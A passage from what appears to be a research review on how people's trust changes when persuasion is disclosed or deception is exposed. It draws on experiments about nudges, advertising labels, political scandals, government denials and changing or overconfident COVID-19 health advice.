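Multiplying the two figures for anger (0.21 × 0.23 ≈ 0.05, or a *d* of about 0.1) gives a rough estimate of how much persuasion a forceful message loses by making people angry. Even this may be too high, since some participants were probably angry because they already disagreed with the message.

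Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, reviewed 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants and found results broadly in line with reactance theory. Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, describes the link the review found between reactance and persuasion as consistent but relatively weak. More commands and exclamation marks in a message did not predict a stronger reaction.

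A message can also annoy people without turning them against its advice. In *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) concluded that messages about how far scientists agree on climate change may provoke reactance among conservatives, but their meta-analysis found no evidence that the messages backfired.

### Nudges that people know about

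A nudge changes how choices are presented to steer people towards one option without removing the others, such as by enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. If influence generally failed once people recognised it, nudges would stop working when they were disclosed. The philosopher Luc Bovens argued that nudges of this kind "typically work best in the dark", and a 2011 House of Lords report warned that full transparency might make them less effective.

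Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You are about to be nudged*, tested this with a hypothetical advance directive, a document recording which treatments a person would want if too ill to say. The participants were Carnegie Mellon University alumni and New York Times readers, with an average age of about 50. The article gives the sample size as 758 in one place and 1,027 in another. The form asked about five treatments, including dialysis and a feeding tube, and came with answers already ticked, which favoured comfort for some participants and prolonging life for others. Anyone who disagreed had to tick a different box and initial it.

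Half the participants learned about the pre-ticked answers before they filled in the form, and half learned afterwards. Everyone then completed a second form with nothing pre-ticked. The table shows how often participants chose comfort, averaged over the five treatments.

| | Comfort pre-ticked | Prolonging life pre-ticked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, no warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
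| First form, after a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| Second form, for those told in between | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

The nudge kept more than half its effect when people knew about it in advance. The effect after a warning was statistically significant for the average of all five treatments, but individually only for dialysis. Among participants told about the nudge afterwards, about two-thirds of its effect remained when they chose again, even though changing their answers now took no extra effort. UCLA Anderson Review's *Are You Nudging Me?* likewise reports that people aren't necessarily put off by knowing that someone is steering them.

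The warning seems to have made people correct their answers rather than rebel. If it had provoked reactance, people whose form favoured comfort should have moved away from comfort, but they chose it slightly more often than unwarned people with the same form (50.7 against 46.9 per cent), though this difference may well be chance. The gap between the two forms narrowed because warned people whose form favoured prolonging life chose comfort much more often than their unwarned counterparts (41.2 against 30.2 per cent). On a separate question about overall goals, more than three-quarters of participants preferred comfort, and the pre-ticked answer made no difference to that choice.

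This experiment is good evidence against a general rule that influence fails once people recognise it, but much weaker evidence about exposed deception, because the researchers had said nothing false and gave participants little reason to suspect a motive. The researchers explained in the warning that different people were receiving different forms as part of a study. Loewenstein and colleagues also measured choices rather than trust. If a hospital secretly steered real patients and they learned of it, most might keep their original choices but still trust the hospital less.

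### Finding out afterwards

A source that labels its message as persuasion is being open about it, even if the label is easy to miss. People who find out only later that a message was meant to persuade them also learn that the source let them read it without knowing this. The table compares the two situations using data from Eisend and colleagues' meta-analysis. It shows the average effect of a disclosure by when it appeared, with the number of effects in brackets.

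| Disclosure appeared | Understanding of persuasive intent | Credibility | Opinion of the brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the content | 0.23 (42) | −0.06 (28) | −0.06 (56) |
| During the content | 0.28 (16) | 0.00 (39) | 0.05 (16) |
| After the content | 0.28 (5) | −0.42 (15) | −0.35 (17) |

Disclosure improved people's understanding of the persuasive intent about equally whenever it came, but it seriously harmed credibility only when it came afterwards. Frank wording also seemed to help. Labels that included the word "advertising" left credibility unchanged on average (0.01), while other labels reduced it by 0.15, though the first average is based on only six effects. On this evidence, people don't much mind an attempt to persuade them if they know about it at the time.

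The estimated loss of trust after late disclosure is probably too high. A correlation of −0.42 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.9, well above the 0.58 that Barnes and colleagues found when students read that a scientist had fabricated data. People probably don't mind a hidden advertisement more than scientific fraud. The fifteen effects could come from a few experiments, which may differ from the others in more than the timing of the disclosure. Participants who read a disclosure last also have it fresh in their minds when they rate the source, whereas those shown a label earlier may not have noticed it.

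Only 15 of the 82 effects on credibility come from late disclosure. Even in these cases, the disclosure is a label that accompanies the content, such as a list of sponsors in a programme's end credits, rather than an accusation from a journalist or a rival. Experiments on recognised persuasion therefore provide plenty of evidence about the effects of openness but very little about the effects of being caught.

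### Distrust of other advertisers

In *The Defensive Consumer*, published in 2007, Peter Darke and Robin Ritchie tested how people respond to advertisements after discovering that an earlier one deceived them. Ray reports that the discovery made people respond less favourably to later advertisements from both the same company and other companies. The effect was still present for advertisements that participants saw 24 hours after the deception.

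Darke and Ritchie's explanation is that the deception lowered people's opinion of advertising and marketing as a whole. Participants seem to have decided that advertisers in general are dishonest, not just the company that deceived them, so companies that had deceived nobody lost credibility too.

A claim that turns out to be wrong can have similar effects. Darke, Ashworth and Main (2010), in *Great expectations and broken promises*, found that distrust caused by misleading claims and by products that fell short of expectations carried over to unrelated products and companies. Some of the spillover from an exposed deception may therefore come from disappointment, which an honest error would also have caused.

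These results are stronger evidence of spillover than Jamison and colleagues found in economics experiments, where deceived participants hardly changed their later behaviour towards a new researcher. The difference may be partly because Jamison and colleagues waited two to three weeks rather than a day. Shoppers also already see advertisers as a group who all want to sell them something, and participants may not have had any such view of experimental economists.

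Public institutions could lose more or less trust than advertisers when a deception is exposed. People expect some exaggeration in advertisements, so a deceptive one confirms a suspicion they can readily apply to the next. Fewer people may suspect health charities of misleading them, which would make it easier to treat one dishonest charity as an exception, but charities also have more trust to lose.

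### Whether a good cause helps

People who support a cause may be less inclined to see its campaigners as manipulative, because they can easily think of a decent motive. The advance-directive experiment fits this idea, though Loewenstein and colleagues did not set out to test it. Learning afterwards that the form had favoured one option changed people's answers mainly when it had pushed them away from comfort, which most participants wanted in general. People whose form had favoured comfort hardly changed their answers (from 46.9 to 47.3 per cent choosing comfort), while those whose form had favoured prolonging life moved about six percentage points towards comfort.

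Agreement with a cause may also make its messages seem less threatening. *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025) reports two experiments with pro-environmental appeals (240 and 259 participants). The researchers varied features of the images, such as whether a face looked angry or happy. Conservatives felt more threatened than liberals whichever version they saw, probably because fewer of them supported the cause. But changing the images affected both groups to a similar degree. Sympathy for the cause seems to have lowered the general level of threat without reducing the added effect of a more provocative image.

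Loyal customers can react worse to pressure than other customers do. Zemack-Rugar, Moore and Fitzsimons (2017) compared how committed and uncommitted customers responded to assertive advertisements. Committed customers expected to feel guilty if they ignored the message, so they felt more pressure to comply. This increased their reactance, and they liked the brand less and allocated less money to it. A charity's regular donors could respond to a demanding appeal in the same way.

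Commercial brands are an imperfect guide to public causes, and the health research does not make up for this. As Petrova notes, Ma and colleagues left out studies of prosocial behaviour, such as organ donation, to keep the motives they compared consistent. Their averages therefore describe messages about people's own health, such as advice to stop smoking, and may not hold for appeals to help others.

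Supporters who discover that campaigners have manipulated them might excuse the tactic because they share the goal, or they might resent it more because they would have helped without it. None of these experiments exposed a campaign's manipulation to its own supporters.

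## Survey experiments on governments caught misleading the public

Political scientists can compare how supporters and opponents of a president or governing party react when a leader misleads them. Respondents typically read a vignette, a short account of an imagined event that varies in one detail, such as whether the leader knew that a claim was false. These experiments are closer to public life than the coin-flip games, but few of the leaders in them deceive people for those people's benefit. They are mostly promoting a policy or protecting their own reputation.

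### Presidents who mislead the public about war

*Limited Spin* (Maxey 2021) reports three survey experiments on presidents who mislead the public about military action. The first tested whether people punish such a president, and whether they punish spin as well as outright lies. The second tested whether the penalty depends on the kind of threat, the president's perceived intent and the outcome of the operation. The third added party loyalty as a factor.

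Maxey found that exposing either spin or deceit lowered support for the president's policies in the short term. On this evidence, spin protects officials and campaigners only while nobody notices what they left out, though they may see it as a safe alternative to lying because nobody can prove them wrong on the facts.

The penalty was smaller when the operation succeeded, but it did not disappear. Mearsheimer was therefore right that success helps a lying leader, but he seems to have underestimated how much people mind the deception itself.

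The most surprising result is that respondents punished presidents as severely for honest mistakes as for intended deception. If officials get no leniency for sincerely believing a false claim, then admitting they knew it was false but meant well looks like a weak defence, because it concedes the intent to mislead and asks people to approve of it. This is an inference, since the result is about mistakes and not about well-meant lies.

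It also applies mainly to support for the policy. Suppose voters back an air strike because the president says the target contains chemical weapons, and it turns out to contain none. They lose their reason for supporting the strike whether he lied or relied on bad intelligence. Intent probably matters more to whether they believe his next claim, just as past fraud hurt a researcher's credibility far more than sloppiness did in Barnes and colleagues' experiment. An honest mistake might therefore reduce support for the current war as much as a lie would, but do less damage to the president's credibility in the next crisis.

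Some people may also regard a false statement as dishonest even if the speaker believed it. Lewandowsky, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *When liars are considered honest*, distinguish honesty as sincerity from honesty as accuracy. A president who repeats faulty intelligence in good faith is sincere but inaccurate, so voters who care about accuracy will still think less of him. Lewandowsky and colleagues also note that people in liberal democracies rank politicians' honesty above "delivering the goods", which fits Maxey's finding that success does not cancel the penalty.

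### Who forgives a lying leader

The penalty varies widely between citizens. In Maxey's third experiment, Republican presidents who cared mainly about their own base could mislead the public with the least political risk. A president who also needs votes from outside the party risks losing more support if the deception is exposed.

Partisans may also apply different standards of truth. In surveys described by Carnegie Mellon University, people judged Donald Trump's allegations that a presidential election was stolen, and how much they stressed factual accuracy depended on their political affiliation. The samples were not nationally representative.

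Willingness to punish a leader for lying also varies with personality. In *Who Punishes Leaders for Lying About the Use of Force?*, Yarhi-Milo and Ribar (2023) proposed that voters judge a president's lies much as they judge lies in their own lives. They examined Machiavellianism, a disposition towards manipulation and deceit, and self-monitoring, which they describe as a strategic and manipulative way of presenting oneself. Most respondents in their vignette experiment were willing to punish a president who lied about the use of force, but those who scored high on either trait were far less willing, and in some cases did not punish him at all.

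Yarhi-Milo and Ribar traced the difference to people's views on how morally acceptable lying is. This explanation is plausible, but researchers cannot assign personalities at random, so the cause may be some other factor linked to these traits. People who forgive a lie because they find lying acceptable may still give little weight to the leader's next statement, like the second listener in the earlier example of Bayes' rule.

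Loyalty does not always protect a leader in a real scandal. *How Political Scandals Affect the Electorate* (von Sikorski, Heiss and Matthes, 2020) surveyed the same 559 people before and just after a major scandal broke late in Austria's 2017 parliamentary election campaign. The scandal particularly damaged the candidate's standing among supporters, probably because opponents already thought too little of the candidate for their opinion to fall much further.

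Leaders can try to limit the damage by letting a subordinate take the blame. In the earlier example, a listener's confidence in a source fell from 80 to 33 per cent when its deception came out. Suppose the source is a president, but a press secretary told the lie, and the listener thinks it equally likely that the president ordered it and that he knew nothing about it. Her confidence in the president should then fall to about 57 per cent, halfway between 33 and 80, so he loses half as much as he would have if he had told the lie himself. He loses this protection if a memo proves he gave the order. Blaming the press secretary also does little for the credibility of the press office, whose next statement the listener will still doubt.

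Records of real governments give this strategy some support. A study of 12 Latin American countries by Camerlo and Pérez-Liñán, reviewed in *The Aftermath of Political Scandals* (von Sikorski, 2018), found that removing ministers early in the term, when there is still time to clean up the administration's image, may improve a president's chances of re-election. The evidence is indirect because it concerns dismissed ministers in general, not subordinates who lied on a president's behalf. Presidents who act early may also be better politicians in other ways.

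### Whether people believe the next denial

Governments often dismiss inconvenient news as false and later have to admit that it was true. In *When “Fake News” Becomes Real*, Wang and Huang (2021) studied how this affects a government's credibility, using a survey experiment in China and a follow-up survey. The experiment used a rumour about car registration policy. One group read only the rumour, another also read the government's denial, and a third learned that the rumour had turned out to be true.

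At first, the denial reduced belief in the rumour among people who read it. People who learned that the denial was false believed it less and were slightly less satisfied with how the government handled car registration.

Big Think's *Study: Do people trust governments less when 'fake news' proves real?* describes a follow-up in which Wang and Huang went back three weeks later to the people who had seen the denial exposed and also recruited new participants. Both groups read a rumour followed by a government denial. Those who had seen the earlier denial exposed were much less likely than the new participants to believe this one, and were less satisfied with the government.

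This is some of the best evidence that exposure damages the credibility of later statements, because it measures belief in the government's next statement weeks rather than minutes later. The comparison is imperfect because people who agree to a second survey may differ from new recruits, for instance by being more interested in politics. The new denial also resembled the old one, so the results may not extend to statements on other subjects, such as vaccine safety. A government can also sincerely deny a plan it later adopts, so some participants may have lost faith in its consistency rather than its honesty.

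Wang and Huang suggest that the exposure was especially memorable because authoritarian countries lack independent media and fact-checkers, so false denials seldom come to light there. An exposure might be less memorable in countries where journalists often catch officials in falsehoods.

A second Chinese experiment seems to point the other way. In *Political Fact-checking and Its Effects on Public Attitudes*, Xiang and Neo (2024) gave 2,186 people information about either the economy or air pollution. A control group read only neutral background. Another group also read a flattering official claim, either that the economy had grown by a healthy 6.7 per cent in 2016 or that Beijing's average fine-particle pollution had fallen by 4 per cent in 2014, to 85.9 micrograms per cubic metre. The last group read the claim and then a correction from credible sources. The air pollution correction came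 from Peking University researchers, who had put the true figure at 98.57. Everyone then rated the state of the economy or the air, and their support for the government, from 0 to 100.

| Comparison | View of the economy | Support (economy) | View of air quality | Support (air quality) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering claim against no claim | +8.7 | +6.6 | +9.0 | +9.6 |
| Corrected claim against uncorrected claim | −3.3 | −2.6 | −4.1 | −2.6 |
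| Corrected claim against no claim | +5.4 | +4.1 | +5.0 | +7.0 |

The correction removed less than half of the support the claim had added, so the government still ended up with more support than if it had made no claim. Neither fall in support was statistically significant by itself, though both came close, and the same drop in two separate groups suggests a small but real loss.

Xiang and Neo's comparisons do not fully support their conclusion that such a government faces no substantial political consequences when its deception comes to light. The control group read neutral background, whereas an honest government would have had to publish the worse figure, so the experiment does not show that a government fares better by deceiving the public and being exposed than by being honest. The correction also lowered belief in the truth of official figures by 4.3 points for the economy and 4.0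 for air pollution. Xiang and Neo did not ask the control group about this belief, so the experiment cannot show whether people who read the claim and its correction trusted official statistics less than people who had read neither.

In both Chinese studies, exposure made people less willing to believe what the government says. The studies differ on broader approval, perhaps because they used different types of exposure. Wang and Huang's participants learned that events had proved the government wrong, whereas Xiang and Neo's read that experts disputed a statistic, which they could have attributed to a difference in method. Some respondents may also have hidden their disapproval. When Communist Party members were excluded, support after the economic correction was no longer reliably higher than in the control group (3.7 points higher, which could be chance), but it was still 6 points higher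 after the correction about air pollution.

Neither government statement was clearly a benevolent deception. Officials might believe that good news about growth keeps people calm and confident, but nobody gave the participants that reason.

### How far beliefs about honesty move trust in government

An exposed deception can harm a whole government only if people's trust in it depends on how honest they think its members are. Martin, Orr and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does in *Political probity increases trust in government*. In 2014 they showed Americans one of three articles. Two looked like New York Times opinion pieces by a law professor who had once been a prosecutor. One argued that political corruption was rampant, and the other that corruption only seemed rampant and most officials were of good character. The control group's article was about two celebrities.

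Martin and colleagues first ran the experiment with 643 online workers, then repeated it with 1,324 people who roughly matched the American population. They measured trust with a standard question about how often one can trust the government in Washington to do what is right, and with a scale of four statements such as "We generally cannot trust politicians." The table gives the change in trust compared with the control group, in standard deviations.

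| Article | Standard question, first sample | Standard question, second sample | Four-statement scale, first sample | Four-statement scale, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians are mostly honest | +0.33 | +0.21 | +0.59 | +0.40 |
| Corruption is rampant | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.14 | 0.00 |

One article defending politicians raised trust noticeably, while the article attacking them had no detectable effect. The standard question measures the size of the increase better than the four statements, because some of those statements are about corruption, which the article discussed. Republicans and Democrats in the control groups differed by about 0.40 standard deviations on the standard question, so the article raised trust by between half and four-fifths of the gap between the parties.

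To test whether any good news would produce the same result, Martin and colleagues gave another 584 people similar articles about corruption or honesty in American football. The articles had no reliable effect on trust in government.

Martin and colleagues think the attack more likely failed because the article told people what they already believed than because trust was too low to fall much further. Under Bayes' rule, a reader who already thinks most politicians are crooked learns almost nothing from reading that they are. Trust was indeed low. More than 80 per cent of the control group gave negative answers to all four statements, and about 30 per cent gave the lowest possible answers. But a statistical model that allowed for this produced similar results.

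A field experiment in Mexico produced a similar result. Researchers distributed flyers about how mayors had spent public money, and in 150 electoral precincts the flyers described corruption. According to J-PAL, a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty policies, this information did not change people's beliefs overall, probably because it confirmed what most voters already thought.

By the same logic, exposure should do most damage to institutions that people consider honest. In the survey of 68 countries by Cologna and colleagues, scientists scored well above the midpoint of the scale for integrity, so many people would be surprised to learn that a group of scientists had misled the public. However, the opinion pieces described the general character of politicians, and people could dismiss a single deception as an exception.

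### Trust in politicians who did nothing wrong

Whether people treat a scandal as an exception affects how far distrust spreads. Psychologists distinguish two ways a bad example can affect a judgement. In assimilation, people include the example in what they are judging, which makes the whole look worse. In a contrast effect, they compare other things with the example, which makes those things look better.

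Bless and Schwarz (1991), in *Scandals and the public's trust in politicians*, demonstrated both effects with the Barschel scandal, a West German affair that they compared to Watergate. The participants were 32 students at the University of Mannheim with no party preference. Half first had to name politicians involved in the scandal. All 32 rated, on a scale from 1 to 11, the trustworthiness of politicians in general and of three named politicians who had played no part in the scandal.

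Among students who rated politicians in general first, those who had just thought about the scandal gave an average rating of 3.4, compared with 5.0 for the others, because they counted the culprits among the politicians they were judging. Among students who rated the three named politicians first, thinking about the scandal raised the average from 4.9 to 5.6, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Students could not include the culprits when judging someone else, so they compared him with the culprits, which made him look honest.

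The same scandal lowered or raised trust in politicians as a class, depending on the order of the questions. Students who had thought about the scandal and then rated the named politicians went on to rate politicians in general at 5.5, against 4.1 for students who had not thought about it. Polls on trust after a scandal may therefore reflect question order as well as public opinion.

Each average comes from only eight students, so the exact figures mean little. But *Reducing context effects by adding context information*, an experiment with 125 students, found the same pattern. Thinking of one untrustworthy politician lowered trust in politicians in general but raised trust in other individual politicians. Both effects were weaker when other relevant politicians also came to mind, so distrust may spread less if people can easily think of honest members of the same profession.

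*Political scandals and vertical contagion in multilevel systems* describes a larger test with two samples of more than 1,000 people each in Scotland, which has its own parliament within the United Kingdom. In the first, some respondents read a reminder of "Partygate", the allegations that Prime Minister Boris Johnson and other officials had held parties during Covid lockdowns. The reminder lowered trust in British ministers and civil servants to behave ethically, and raised trust in Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament by about as much.

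This did not work in reverse. A reminder of a 2023 police investigation into the finances of Scotland's governing party did not raise trust in British politicians and had little effect on trust in anyone else. Most Scots' opinions of Westminster may have been too settled and too low for a Scottish scandal to improve them.

In the two German experiments and the Scottish one, researchers reminded people of a scandal or a politician they probably already knew about. This isolates the effect of having a scandal in mind. If the scandal had already lowered everyone's trust, that effect is smaller than the full effect of learning about it.

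The research suggests that if a health agency's deception were exposed, trust in "health officials" would probably fall, while trust in a family doctor might hold steady or even rise. The result depends on whom people group with the agency. Another agency that had visibly opposed the deception could benefit from the comparison, but one that had repeated the same message would look like part of the deception. In Darke and Ritchie's advertising experiments, distrust spread to other companies, which looks like assimilation.

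Distrust of one policy also does not always spread to related ones. Maxey (2025) observes in *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force* that growing scepticism about the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq did not undermine Americans' support for broader internationalist policies.

### From imagined scandals to real ones

Reviews of research on political scandals provide clearer evidence of damage to the politicians involved than of how far that damage spreads. Von Sikorski's review of 78 studies, with more than 54,000 participants, found that scandals generally worsened opinions of the politicians involved. The effect varied with the politician's characteristics and behaviour, people's prior attitudes, the context and the type of scandal. Hypocrisy increased the damage. In studies of politicians who admitted to an affair, people judged those who had campaigned on moral values more harshly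 than those who had not. An organisation that presents itself as a defender of truth could likewise be judged more harshly if it is caught deceiving people.

Von Sikorski could not calculate an average effect because most of the studies did not report enough information, so the review does not show whether assimilation or contrast is larger. Corruption and sex scandals made up 61 per cent of the cases, and neither is much like deception for the public good. More than two-thirds of the studies used student samples.

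*The Electoral Consequences of Scandals*, by Praino and Stockemer, also concludes that politicians involved in scandals tend to win fewer votes and are more likely to lose elections, while the effect on turnout is unclear. The critique *Political scandals and meta-analyses* points out that Praino and Stockemer mostly counted how many studies found an effect in each direction. This method can show the direction of an effect but not its size.

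In the Austrian panel, the candidate's supporters who knew most about the scandal came to trust other politicians less, a detail about spillover that is missing from the reviews. This could happen even when their opinion of the candidate did not fall. Supporters may excuse their own side and conclude that politics in general is dirty. If so, a campaign that checks only its own approval ratings will overlook part of the harm. However, the panel compared people before and after a scandal in the last phase of an election, so other events in the campaign may have contributed.

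The most serious doubt about vignettes comes from *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (2020), a meta-analysis of experiments that told voters about corrupt politicians. In survey experiments, corruption reduced a candidate's vote share by about 32 percentage points. In field experiments, where researchers informed voters before real elections, the average effect was zero.

Field experiments probably understate how much exposing corruption reduces a candidate's support, because some voters never read the leaflet or learned little from it. Surveys probably overstate it, because everyone reads the accusation, condemning corruption is the respectable answer, and respondents lose nothing by abandoning an imaginary candidate. A real voter may have to choose between a corrupt mayor who repaired the roads and an honest candidate from a party she detests.

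The gap is a reason to doubt the size of the penalties in experiments like Maxey's, but it is weaker evidence about trust than about votes, because people can vote for a politician they don't believe. Martin and colleagues also cite a series of field experiments in which newspaper articles about political scandals had strong and lasting effects on political trust. Real exposure may therefore change people's views of an official's honesty more than it changes their votes.

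Most of these studies also measured opinions within minutes. Xiang and Neo's survey took participants about two minutes on average in a pilot, and Martin and colleagues did not contact their participants again. Wang and Huang's three weeks is longer, but a major scandal can stay in the news for months while journalists uncover new details and officials change their story. Fewer than 10 per cent of the studies in von Sikorski's review took account of how intense the news coverage was.

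## Survey experiments on reversed and overconfident health advice

A health agency may reverse its advice because new evidence proved the old advice wrong, or because officials had knowingly misled people and could no longer keep up the deception. The public often can't tell which. Suppose an agency says in March that children rarely spread a virus, and in September that they spread it as much as adults do. Parents see the same two statements whether scientists found new evidence over the summer or officials had hidden their doubts to keep schools open.

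In most experiments on changing health advice, the advice changes because of new evidence or for no stated reason. They therefore reveal more about how being visibly wrong damages trust than about how deception does. The two effects overlap, though, because some people take an honest reversal as a sign of deceit. *Crisis Messaging Journeys* (2025) describes what happened when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told vaccinated people that they no longer needed masks, then stressed masks again as the Delta variant weakened the vaccines' protection. Some people accused the agency of colluding with teachers' unions, and its later clarifications did little to reduce the confusion.

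### Reminders that advice has changed

Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021), in *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, tested the effect of reminding people of such reversals. In October 2020 they gave 300 Canadians and Americans four short passages about COVID-19, covering masks, infected people without symptoms, social distancing and children. Some participants read passages stressing that the science or the advice had changed, for example that officials had first advised against masks and now recommended them. The others read similar passages stressing that it had stayed the same. Everyone then rated scientists and public health authorities on seven-point scales.

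The reminders of change lowered ratings of scientists' expertise by 0.44 points and of their trustworthiness by 0.36. The differences for health authorities were 0.47 and 0.31, though the second just missed statistical significance. Canadians who saw the reminders were also less willing to download a contact-tracing app (2.41 out of 5, against 3.16 for those who did not), while Americans' willingness was equally low in both groups. The reminders had no detectable effect on plans to get a COVID-19 vaccine, perhaps because more than 80 per cent of participants already expected to get one.

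In a second study, with 1,399 Americans, some participants first read a 98-word forewarning. In it, they read that better evidence can replace today's best evidence, and were asked to imagine being a health authority that has to keep up with the changes. The table shows average ratings of health authorities (out of 7) and intention to get vaccinated (out of 5).

| | No forewarning, advice constant | No forewarning, advice changed | Forewarning, advice constant | Forewarning, advice changed |
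|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 5.30 | 4.91 | 5.01 | 5.09 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.17 | 4.80 | 4.98 | 5.08 |
| Vaccination intention | 3.81 | 3.62 | 3.79 | 3.87 |

Reminders of change did modest harm among people who had not read the forewarning. Calculated from the averages and their spread, the effect size (*d*) was about 0.28 for expertise, 0.24 for trustworthiness and 0.15 for vaccination intention. Among people who had read the forewarning, the reminders made no reliable difference to any of the three.

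The forewarning raised trustworthiness ratings by 0.28 points for authorities whose advice had changed, but it lowered expertise ratings by 0.29 points for authorities whose advice had stayed the same. People who have just read that good advice changes may wonder why this advice hasn't. The study had no neutral group, so it cannot show whether changing advice harms an agency's reputation or consistent advice improves it.

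Such a message might work less well for an agency than it did for the researchers. Gretton and colleagues note that people might dismiss it as an excuse if it came from the officials who were changing their advice, and suggest that someone else deliver it. Most of the changes they tested were also towards greater caution, and people may be more forgiving when officials start strict and then relax.

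The forewarning works by giving people an innocent explanation, that the advice follows the science. An agency that had deceived people would be deceiving them again by using it. If officials had really advised against masks to save them for hospitals, that explanation would be at best incomplete, and anyone who discovered the true reason could hold two misleading statements against the officials.

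### A president who had played down the danger

*When guidance changes* (Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey, 2021) studies whether a government's earlier statements affect belief in its latest ones. In early April 2020, the researchers showed 1,900 Americans the CDC's current projection of coronavirus deaths and measured how far participants revised their own estimates. Participants' pay depended on the task, which gave them a reason to take their estimates seriously.

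Some participants also read examples of President Trump playing down the virus, while others read neutral statements, such as that the virus had affected American life. Everyone then read statements in which he acknowledged the danger. Those who had first read about him playing it down revised their estimates less in response to the projection and reported less trust in the government.

Rafkin and colleagues compare this to extracting a signal from a noisy source. In the simplest models of this kind, people move part of the way from their old estimate towards the official one:

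new estimate = old estimate + *w* × (official projection − old estimate)

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when people think the source is more informative. In a hypothetical example, a woman expects 60,000 deaths and reads a projection of 100,000. If she gives the projection a weight of 0.5, she revises her estimate to 80,000. If a reminder of earlier false reassurance lowers the weight to 0.3, she revises it only to 72,000.

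An official's kind motive does not necessarily give a listener more reason to rely on what he says. If he distorts the numbers to keep people calm, she may learn as little about the real danger as if he did it to win votes. She could correct for the distortion if she knew its direction and size, but a government that has decided to manage her feelings might play down one danger and exaggerate the next.

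The result is also a sign of spillover, because the president's words reduced belief in a health agency's projection. But the agency was part of his government, so participants had more reason to connect the two than they would with an independent hospital or university.

Gretton and colleagues note that the reminder may have worked for a reason other than inconsistency. By April 2020 many participants knew that the virus was dangerous, and the president's early statements may have looked wrong to them whatever he said later. The experiment also did not tell participants his motive. *A Failure to Communicate?* reports that the public learned only in September that he had told an interviewer in March he was playing down the threat to avoid panic. The experiment therefore shows how people responded to false reassurance before anyone offered them a benevolent explanation for it.

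### Certainty that later proves false

Officials can mislead people by sounding more certain of a figure than they are, even if the figure is correct. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, tested the effects of such overconfidence on 328 British adults in November 2020. Participants imagined a government representative announcing a new COVID-19 vaccine. In one version, the representative confirmed that the vaccine was 60 per cent effective and would allow restrictions to end. In the other, he gave a range of 50 to 70 per cent, explained that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and said that restrictions might end.

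Participants then imagined finding, a week later, the most reliable research, which put the figure nearer to 40 per cent. The researchers measured trust before and after this news. The table shows, as Cohen's *d*, how much more favourable people were after the cautious announcement than after the confident one.

| | Before the contradiction | After the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the representative | 0.01 | 0.34 |
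| Confidence in the representative | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Intention to get vaccinated | 0.01 | 0.20 |

The confident announcement did not increase trust in the representative at first, and it reduced trust in him later. The evidence that it also reduced vaccination intention was weaker, because that difference just missed statistical significance.

Trust fell considerably in both groups, but it fell less when the representative was cautious. His cautious forecast was also wrong, since 40 per cent lies outside the range he gave. The experiment therefore compares overconfidence with honesty from the start when both forecasts were wrong.

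Participants never learned whether the confident representative knew that the evidence was weaker than he made it sound. Batteux and colleagues suggest that people may see unwarranted certainty as intentionally misleading. If some participants did, the loss of trust in the experiment partly reflects perceived deception. The cautious announcement gave a range, explained the reason for it and made more tentative promises, so the experiment cannot show which of these differences helped.

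Earlier research that Batteux and colleagues review gives mixed support. People who learned that a terrorist attack had occurred thought better of intelligence forecasters who had admitted uncertainty. When financial forecasts failed, people also had less trust in forecasters who had not admitted uncertainty, though they did not pull out of the investment. Admitting uncertainty made no detectable difference when geologists forecast unlikely events.

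*Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, reports a larger test with 2,165 British adults in December 2020. Participants read a manufacturer's estimate of either how effective a vaccine was or how often it caused serious side effects. Each saw a single figure, the same figure with a range, or the range with an explanation of why nobody could be more exact. After some unrelated questions, they read an update, based on a few months of use, in which the result was at the pessimistic end of the range, for example serious side effects in 6 people out of 10,000 instead of 2.

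Giving a range at the start did not reduce willingness to take the vaccine. The only detectable drawback was that people rated the vaccine 0.16 points less safe on a scale from 0 to 6, and this happened only when the range for side effects came with an explanation. After the update about effectiveness, people who had seen a range were more willing to be vaccinated than those who had seen the single figure. After the update about side effects, the same difference fell just short of statistical significance, perhaps because 6 in 10,000 still sounds rare.

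People who had seen a range were also more likely to say that the vaccine had turned out as they expected. Stedtnitz and colleagues conclude that the range had prepared them for bad news. However, seeing a range did little to protect their opinions of the vaccine's safety or effectiveness, and the experiment did not measure their trust in the manufacturer. The results support Batteux and colleagues' view that admitting uncertainty does little harm at first, but they are weaker evidence that it preserves trust in the speaker.

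How officials express uncertainty seems to affect trust. Stedtnitz and colleagues cite work by van der Bles and colleagues in which verbal descriptions of uncertainty reduced trust in the statistics and their source, while numerical ranges did not. Reviews also suggest that people react worst to uncertainty that comes from disagreement among experts.

Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, predicted that admitting uncertainty would reduce trust more when the evidence fits what people already believe. For example, someone who is sure that a chemical causes cancer may be annoyed by a scientist who agrees but adds caveats. If the prediction is right, communicators who speak mainly to their own supporters will think candour is worse for public trust than it is.

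### What frankness and alarm do in the short run

According to *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects*, some people who call for openness about vaccines think it will change people's beliefs and increase uptake, while others see it as a way to maintain trust or simply as a duty.

Petersen, Bor and colleagues found in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* that being open about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to accept it but increased trust. The experiments had more than 13,000 participants, half of them Danish and half American, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. An agency that judged its openness only by that week's vaccination figures would therefore consider it a mistake.

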